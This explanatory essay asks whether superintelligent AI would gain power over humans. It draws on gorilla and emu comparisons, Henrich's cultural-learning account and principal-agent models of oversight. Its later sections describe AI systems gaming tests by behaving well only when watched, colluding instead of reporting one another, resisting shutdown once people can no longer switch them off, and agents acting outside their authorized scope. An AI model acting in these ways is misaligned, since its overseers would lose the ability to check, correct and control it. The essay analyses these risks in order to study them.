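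François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, goes further than Kelly. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, and that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows, instead of how many skills it has. A program that has played millions of games of chess may be very skilled without being intelligent in this sense. He designed the first ARC puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns, so the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what it has practised. It doesn't show that the models learn as efficiently as people do, because they began with far more training.

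### What the general factor shows

Defenders of a single scale often cite human intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, *g*. In the simplest model, a person's score on test *i* is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ,

where λᵢ measures how closely the test tracks *g* and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. If every score has a variance of 1 and λ is 0.7 for two tests, the correlation between them is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is good evidence against the idea that human abilities are unrelated.

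*g*, the general factor behind scores on different mental tests, may not be a single mechanism that engineers could turn up. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that positive correlations between test scores can also arise if each test draws on a random selection of many independent abilities. If every test uses half of them, any two tests will have a correlation of about 0.5 because of the abilities they share. Harmful mutations that affect many parts of the brain could also make abilities rise and fall together.

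The general factor also describes differences among people, so we can't use it to place a mouse or a machine on the same scale as people. IQ scores have a similar limit because they rank people against one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On a normal curve, only about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more, so probably no one alive would. Slate Star Codex cites the physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. Such people might be possible, but we couldn't work out what they could do from an IQ score.

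### What physics allows

The best argument that machines have room to surpass human intelligence rests on the physical differences between brains and computers. In his TED talk, Bostrom pointed out that a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor operates billions of times a second. Signals travel along nerves at 100 metres per second at most, while computer signals can approach the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, but a computer can fill a warehouse.

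Signal speed limits the practical size of a brain or machine, because signals take longer to cross a larger one. A nerve signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels about 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could have the same internal delay as a brain. Comparing neurons with transistors is less informative, because a neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires, while a transistor is only a switch.

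Copying may be a larger advantage than speed. Every new surgeon has to train for many years, but a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has another computer to run it on. Copies can also share what they find. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence observes on his blog, Inverse Probability (2016), that people can think far more than they can communicate, so most of their conclusions stay in their own heads. Computers can pass on results about as fast as they produce them. Lawrence argues from this that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, and that machines might never reproduce abilities that people developed because they communicate so slowly. But the difference in communication speed is also a reason to expect groups of machines to work together better than groups of people.

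Human brains are also unlikely to be an upper limit because evolution shaped them for life as hunters and gatherers, not for physics. Yudkowsky notes that people have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which a cheap calculator does instantly. This proves that machines can surpass people at arithmetic, as Stockfish does at chess, but neither example proves that machines could surpass people by as much in science or politics.

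### Where the gains might run out

More computing power doesn't improve every kind of thinking equally. Davis objects that running faster only saves time, because a machine one-tenth as fast can do all the same things in ten times as long. This is right about what a machine could eventually do, but time often matters, as it would for a scientist who needed 300 years to make a discovery and died before making it.

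Extra copies help with some tasks more than others. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching together would be only a little faster than one. Copies are more useful when answers are easy to check. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, though, so their attempts wouldn't be fully independent.

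Some tasks also have a ceiling, such as perfect play in draughts, which programs reached 13 years after passing the best humans. Chess programs are not known to have reached such a ceiling. Benchmarks have ceilings too, so a score near 100% on FrontierMath shows that the test has become too easy, not that a program has reached the limit of mathematics.

Chollet's 2017 essay argues that science has diminishing returns as well. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he thinks progress has been roughly steady because each new discovery takes more work than the last. If the same is true of AI research, a machine that improves itself might need more effort for each improvement, unlike the machine in Urban's story. How far it got would then depend on whether its abilities grew faster than the difficulty of improving them further.

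Alexander saw a less comforting possibility in the evidence that human intelligence varies widely. If the gap between Einstein and an average person is as large as the gap between that person and a mouse, AI should take a long time to cross it, but evolution must have crossed it quickly. That would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admitted that AI progress up to 2017 hadn't followed this pattern.

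A machine could be far more capable than any person without being much better than the best human in any one field. Nobody is among the world's best at all of mathematics, medicine, law, programming and persuasion. A machine that only matched the best person in each would have a combination of abilities no human has ever had, and its owners could run thousands of copies of it.

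## Did individual intelligence give humans power over other animals?

Even if minds far above the human level are possible, they wouldn't necessarily have power over people. Supporters often point to apes to argue that they would. Stuart Russell named this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible*. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes him defining it as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among much more intelligent machines. Gorillas and humans share ancestors from about ten million years ago, and people now decide whether gorillas keep their forests.

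Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species, that people will build machines with superhuman intelligence, and that they will therefore have to keep power "forever" over things more powerful than themselves.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo developed a longer version, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). The name refers to the possibility that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo defended four claims: that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. He thought there was a significant chance of all four unless people made a concerted effort to prevent it.

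The gorillas are relevant mainly to the last claim. In a 2020 debate with Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that comparisons with animals confuse intelligence with dominance. Like the biologist who wrote to Hawking, he traced the human urge to dominate to natural selection, which has no part in designing a machine. His objection applies to the motive claim but not the capability claim.

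The capability claim assumes that intelligence caused humans to gain power over other animals, and that premise needs testing. According to a 2024 op-ed in the Taipei Times, humans developed much bigger brains, "leading to effective world domination". If human dominance came mainly from something else, a more intelligent machine might not gain the same power.

### Brains and neurons

Human brains are about three times as heavy as those of other great apes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have counted neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. The figures for apes are partly estimates based on how neuron numbers grow with brain size in other primates.

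| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 0.5 kg | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Orangutan | about 0.4 kg | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |

Humans have roughly two to three times as many neurons as other great apes, both in the cortex and in the brain as a whole. That difference is small compared with the difference in power between humans and other apes. This mismatch could mean that a modest increase in brainpower brings an enormous increase in power, which would be alarming, or that brainpower isn't the main cause of human power.

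Neuron counts alone can't show whether individual intelligence gave humans power over other animals. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a human, and has no technology. But it also has no hands and lives in water, where it can't make fire. Neanderthals had hands, fire and brains about as large as ours, but they died out. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it's hard to say in what sense elephants dominate moths.

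### Toddlers against apes

If humans owe their power over other animals to general intelligence, they should be better than apes at most kinds of thinking from an early age. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this against the cultural intelligence hypothesis. That hypothesis holds that humans have special skills for learning from others, and that most of their other advantages develop from these.

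Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children of about two and a half, who were too young to attend school or read. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward hidden under one of three moving cups or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six were social. In one, a person showed how to get a reward out of a tube. Children tended to copy the method, while apes bit the tube or tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

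| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Average score on physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Average score on social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Copying accounts for most of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. Children scored about 86% on the tube problems and chimpanzees about 10%. The social score is the average of three groups of tasks, including this one, so the tube problems contribute about 25 of the 38 points in the gap. Chimpanzees did better at pulling in food with a stick, scoring about 74% to the children's 23%.

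These results fit the cultural hypothesis well, but they are limited as evidence for it. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared nearly grown apes with toddlers. Adult humans would outperform any chimpanzee on the physical tasks, though they would also have had years of teaching. The demonstrators were also human, which probably helped the children.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the tests to 13 macaques and five baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the great apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use, and at none of the social tasks. Either a chimpanzee's larger brain gives it surprisingly little advantage, or the tests miss much of that advantage. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the tests were designed to identify specifically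 human skills, so they may understate both what other primates can do and how much those primates differ from one another. If the tests barely distinguish macaques from chimpanzees, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weaker evidence that the two have equal physical intelligence.

Chimpanzees may also understand others better than their scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object was hidden, as if expecting the person to search there.

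### Henrich's case for culture

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University, gave the best-known version of the cultural explanation in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. He argues that people are successful because they copy skills that earlier generations improved a little at a time, not because each person is clever enough to work out how to live. People often copy these skills without knowing why the skills work.

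One of his examples is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, then leave part of it to stand for two days before baking it. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so someone who experimented with shortcuts would conclude that most of this work was pointless. But the cyanide left after boiling causes harm over years. The person never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake, so intelligence is little help.

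Henrich also collects stories of explorers who starved or sickened in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were stranded at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers learned to gather it but apparently not to prepare it properly. They ate large amounts and grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, while King joined the Yandruwandha and survived.

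These men were presumably about as intelligent as their hosts, so intelligence can't explain who survived. But besides lacking local skills, they were exhausted from walking across most of the continent and back, they had missed their support party by a few hours, and Burke had driven away people who were offering help. Henrich also chose which stories to include. Alexander Selkirk, one of the models for Robinson Crusoe, lived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years, though he still had some benefits of culture, including a musket, a knife and a herd of goats that earlier sailors had left.

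### What happened in Tasmania?

If accumulated skills explain success, a group that loses contact with others should sometimes lose skills. Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools there from earlier periods but none from the last 3,500 years or so, and people stopped eating fish at about the same time. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland.

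Henrich explained the loss with a mathematical model in 2004. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck or insight, and a larger group has more chances of a lucky one. The average level of skill changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly easy skill with α/β = 7, that takes about 620 people. For a harder one with α/β = 9, it takes about 4,600. Estimates of Tasmania's population before colonization are mostly in the thousands, so on this model it could have kept simple skills while losing difficult ones. Nobody involved would have become any less intelligent.

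Critics dispute the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends on their environment, not their population size, and that Tasmanians may not have needed more elaborate tools. Giving up fish could have been sensible where seals and shellfish were plentiful. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and several archaeologists argued that population size does not explain past changes in technology. The written evidence is poor because British colonists destroyed Tasmanian society within a few decades.

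A better documented case comes from the Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. The group went without both for about forty years, until visitors from Baffin Island taught them again. They could use the tools well once they were taught, so they had lacked knowledge rather than ability.

### Three hundred thousand years

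*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were rare. Geneticists often put the long-term effective population, a measure related to the number of breeding adults, at around 10,000, although the true number was larger. When farming began about 12,000 years ago, after 96% of the species' history, there were probably a few million people, compared with more than eight billion now.

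Human brains didn't change enough in those 12,000 years to account for this. A baby from 50,000 years ago would probably do fine in a modern school. So a further rise in individual intelligence isn't what turned a few million foragers into a species that could destroy every gorilla forest on Earth.

But people had considerable power over other animals well before farming. They had reached every continent except Antarctica, and they probably helped wipe out many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas, though scientists disagree about how much climate contributed. Chimpanzees have never left the forests and savannas of tropical Africa. Foragers also had culture, however, and it was already far beyond anything a chimpanzee has.

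### One genius or a whole society

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace draws a partly reassuring conclusion from the cultural explanation. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes from other people's discoveries and from markets, banks and the internet. An AI that was only as intelligent as a human would, on its own, be in Alice's position.

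Grace thinks people confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. If it took three years, that is 300,000 person-years of work. An AI ten times as productive as the average worker would need 30,000 years to do it alone.

She also argues that an AI's share of society's power would depend on what people let it do, including whether it could own property or hold a job with authority. Its discoveries would usually be sold, and the money would go to its owners. It would then add to a stock of technology that everyone can use, rather than building a private one.

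Defenders can fairly reply that the capacity for culture is itself a feature of the mind. Access to human culture has not made up for the difference between chimpanzee and human minds. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, in their home alongside their infant son, and continued for nine months. Gua was ahead of the boy at several things early on, but she never learned to speak, while he began to imitate her food calls. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts don't suit speech, so later researchers taught them signs. Washoe, the most famous, learned more than a hundred, but none of the chimpanzees has acquired a human culture.

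Learning from others and solving problems alone may not be separate abilities. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, whose wild relatives are sociable, with the more solitary species from Borneo. The Sumatrans solved problems better, as one would expect if natural selection for social learning also improved individual learning, though two species can differ for many other reasons.

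Russell doesn't treat human intelligence as entirely inborn. In the debate with Pinker, he noted anecdotal evidence that children raised without other people don't learn to use symbols in the normal way, and suggested that growing up among symbol users may help enormously. Ngo allows for culture even more clearly, arguing that intelligence lets people "coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology", and that AIs will become better at the tasks that give humans control. Grace's objection is much stronger against the idea of a lone genius than against Ngo's argument, because Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to matter.

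The evidence suggests that individual intelligence was only part of what gave humans power over other animals. Chimpanzees in human homes show that culture isn't enough without the right kind of mind. Humans also needed time and other people, as the long history of small human populations shows. The gorilla comparison therefore supports the claim that a group of more capable minds could come to dominate if it could build up and share knowledge, but it doesn't support the claim that anything more intelligent than any person would be more powerful than humanity.

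### Would AIs have a culture of their own?

Unlike Alice, AI systems start with humanity's written knowledge and can be copied. A million copies, each as productive as an average worker, could in principle do the Manhattan Project's 300,000 person-years of work in under four months, not counting the time to build factories. They would also avoid the losses that Henrich's model describes, since an exact copy has an α of zero. Grace accepts much of this. Her best guess is that AIs will easily beat people at using humanity's stock of information and at coordinating, which could leave them better placed than comparing individual intelligence alone suggests.

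Testing whether groups of AIs make cumulative progress would help to decide the matter. Researchers could have a thousand copies of an AI work in a difficult field for several months, then check whether later work builds on earlier work or the copies repeat one another's mistakes. If the group gets little further than one copy would with the same amount of computing, Grace's picture of a talented individual is the better guide, but if its progress keeps building, the group is more like a society.

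It also matters how much essential knowledge nobody has written down. Burke and Wills saw people eating nardoo but did not learn what made it safe. Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from its builders' work even though no document explains all of it. One test would be to have an AI guide beginners through a delicate laboratory procedure using only published instructions, and compare their results with those of people who trained beside an expert. An AI that did badly would need people's cooperation for a long time before it could run an industry without them.

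## When does the less intelligent party stay in control?

Gorillas lost control of their forests to a more intelligent species, but sometimes the less intelligent party seems to prevail. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave several examples in a talk to web developers, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). As with chess and the anthill, we should ask what caused each outcome and whether the same cause would apply between people and a superintelligence. It also matters what the weaker party won, because it can survive, or get its way once, without being in control.

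### Cats

Cegłowski imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. However much Hawking knew about cats, he couldn't talk this one into going. Cegłowski anticipated the objection that Hawking was disabled, and replied that an AI on a server would also have no body and would have to persuade people to do things for it. His second version features Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could use his hands, but his intelligence wouldn't help him much to wrestle the cat.

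Hawking can't persuade his cat because it doesn't understand language. An AI can use language to persuade people, and in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues one was more persuasive than elite debaters. Einstein's cat can stay out of its carrier mainly because its owner doesn't want to hurt it. A vet with a thick towel or a sedative can usually get a cat into a carrier. Even a cat that stays out still lives where its owner chooses, and the owner decides whether it will have kittens.

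### Emus

In Cegłowski's next example, Australian troops drove out in fast trucks with mounted machine guns to massacre emus. In his telling, the emus won by scattering.

The campaign did go badly, but it was much smaller than he suggests. In November 1932, about 20,000 emus were damaging farms in Western Australia, and the army sent Major Gwynydd Meredith with two men, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. According to Australian Geographic's *Looking back*, one gun jammed during an ambush, and a truck-mounted gun couldn't keep up with the birds. The government recalled the men within a week, after they had killed between 50 and 200 emus.

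The army soon went back and did better. By December, Meredith claimed 986 kills from 9,860 rounds, plus 2,500 birds that had later died of their wounds. Popular Science's *Emus once faced down the Australian army—and won* doubts the first figure because it comes to exactly ten rounds per bird, and calls the second essentially speculation. Even if the first figure is right, the army killed only about 5% of the emus.

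Hunters killed far more emus. The state paid them a bounty for each one, and they claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Australian Geographic puts the number killed in Western Australia between 1945 and 1960 at about 284,700, yet Australia's emu population is stable today. Whitehouse (1976) concluded in *Bounty systems in vermin control* that the bounties had not reduced emu numbers, probably because hunters mostly killed animals that would have died anyway. Western Australia now relies mainly on a 1,200-kilometre fence, according to Discover Wildlife's *Australian officials declared war on this giant bird after it destroyed crops*.

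Emus survived because they had most of a continent to live in and bred fast enough to replace their losses. The farmers also didn't need to exterminate the emus, since they only wanted to protect their wheat.

Emus on King Island, south of the mainland, had much less room. English sealers settled there around 1802 and trained dogs to hunt them, and one sealer claimed to have killed at least 300. The birds were extinct soon afterwards (Heupink, Huynen and Lambert, 2011, *Ancient DNA Suggests Dwarf and ‘Giant’ Emu Are Conspecific*). The sealers were presumably no more intelligent than Meredith's gunners, but their prey could not leave the island.

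People live in more places than emus do but, as with the ants, being so widespread would protect them only if a superintelligence's projects left some of those places alone. Even then, people would survive without being in control, like the emus behind their fence.

### Pathogens

Bacteria and viruses don't think, but they kill millions of people every year. They succeed because they are numerous and reproduce quickly. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through about 26,000 generations in a year. When a drug kills most of them, any resistant ones multiply, so a population can overcome a drug without understanding it.

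A less intelligent opponent can still be dangerous if it reproduces quickly. But people facing a superintelligence wouldn't have this advantage. The AI would be the side that reproduces quickly, because it is software that anyone with enough computers can copy.

Humans sometimes defeat pathogens, too. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980. A more intelligent party can also try another method when one fails. After shooting and a long fence failed to control Australia's rabbits, scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to kill them. It killed most of the rabbits within a few years, although the survivors' descendants became more resistant.

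### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in August 2025 that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, Fortune (2025) reported. He expects capable AI systems to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he wants developers to give them something like a maternal instinct toward people.

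One objection is that a superintelligence could rewrite its own code and remove the maternal instinct. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) gives Hinton's answer. A mother woken by crying may want to sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose that instinct, because she knows her baby would suffer without it. An AI that cared about people would have the same reason to keep the instinct.

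This is a good answer, but it explains how concern for people might last, not how to create it. Natural selection favoured mothers who looked after their young, and Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution had put enormous effort into shaping the instinct. AI has no such history, and Entrepreneur reports that Hinton didn't know how to build the instinct into a machine.

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that maternal instinct isn't reliable even in people. Many mothers don't bond with their babies right away. When a parent fails, relatives or a court can step in, but perhaps nobody could if a superintelligence neglected people. Parents also put their own children first, so an AI with maternal feelings for its owners might treat everyone else badly.

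It is also an overstatement to say that a baby controls its mother. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but she chooses its food, doctor and home. Most children eventually take over these decisions, whereas humanity might never take them over from AI. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes a slide in which Hinton says AI should want people to realize "their full but rather limited potential".

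### Employers, voters and their experts

Hinton was wrong that a baby controlling its mother is the only model of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. Patients direct surgeons, company owners direct engineers, and voters direct ministers and generals, although the people giving the instructions usually know much less about the work. He wants AI companies to give up the idea of AI as an executive assistant, but delegation is the closest model of how people use AI today.

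Economists call the main difficulty with delegation the principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it for them. The agent has their own interests and usually knows more, so the principal often can't tell good work from bad, or bad luck from dishonesty. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never find out whether the old one was broken.

Paying for results helps only if the principal can measure the result they want. Governments that paid bounties wanted to protect crops and livestock, but they paid for scalps and heads. Whitehouse quotes a 1922 report from Michigan about hunters who sewed ears onto pieces of pelt to make fake woodchuck scalps and passed off blackbird heads as those of baby crows. Others stole scalps that officials had already paid for. In 1969 South Australia raised its dingo bounty from $2 to $6 while neighbouring states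 still paid $2. The number of scalps rose from about 3,000 to 19,490, and Whitehouse couldn't tell how many had come from across the border.

Even honest hunters had reason to go where animals were plentiful rather than where the animals were causing trouble. None of this required the hunters to be more intelligent than the officials, only to know more about where the scalps came from.

A simple model shows what keeps the problem manageable. Suppose an agent could gain G by cheating, the chance of being caught is q, and being caught would cost the agent L. Even a completely selfish agent will stay honest if

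qL > G.

Suppose an accountant could steal £50,000 but would lose a career and reputation worth £500,000 if caught. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected loss is £100,000, which is more than the accountant would gain. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected loss is only £25,000 and stealing becomes profitable.

Among humans, q is often high enough because people have similar abilities. An owner who can't follow the accounts can hire a second accountant who can. Courts and reputations make L large, since a convicted embezzler will struggle to find another job. G is limited because experts depend on other people for nearly everything they need. Many experts also have consciences and wouldn't cheat even if they stood to gain.

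These protections can fail even between people of equal intelligence. Generals take orders from civilians who know less about war and have no tanks. But the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded.

With a superintelligence, all three quantities could change for the worse. If nobody could follow its work, q would fall. L would be large while people could retrain it or switch it off, but close to zero once they couldn't. G might be control of everything people now own.

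Hinton says q could fall through the "Volkswagen effect", in which an AI notices that it is being tested and behaves better until the test ends. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. The deception lasted for years, until outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Volkswagen then paid billions in fines and settlements. Regulators regained control because other people understood engines as well as Volkswagen did and the company couldn't escape the courts.

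People could keep q high for some kinds of work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. A person could therefore use proofs from a far better mathematician without having to trust that mathematician. A plan for the next twenty years is much harder to check. People could also use one AI to audit another. But copies of the same model might share a fault, and different systems might gain more by cooperating with each other than by reporting each other to people.

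*Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had acted outside their authorized scope. OpenAI later suspended the rollout of a new model, according to Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*. Developers could still find out what these agents had done and hold systems back, so they hadn't lost control altogether. But the systems were well short of superintelligence, and we can't tell from the disclosed cases how many others went unnoticed.

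### What does a counterexample prove?

The emus on the mainland and an amateur who beats Stockfish with an extra queen are each enough to refute the claim that the more intelligent party always wins. But a warning about AI doesn't require that claim to be true. Even if the weaker party stayed safe in nine cases out of ten, a one-in-ten chance of disaster for humanity would be alarming.

Famous cases are a poor sample for judging whether the more intelligent party *usually* wins. People remember the emu campaign because its result was so surprising. Heupink and colleagues list four kinds of emu, from the mainland, Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, and only the mainland kind survives. Tasmania also lost the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator. *Letting the ‘cat’ out of the bag* describes how hunters wiped it out in the wild. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936, less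 than four years after the emu campaign ended.

People delegate to experts every day and it mostly goes well, so a sample of human working relationships would look very different. Which sample is the better guide depends on whether people can still check an AI's work, penalize it and replace it. Developers can try to preserve those conditions, although they can't make humans reproduce like bacteria.
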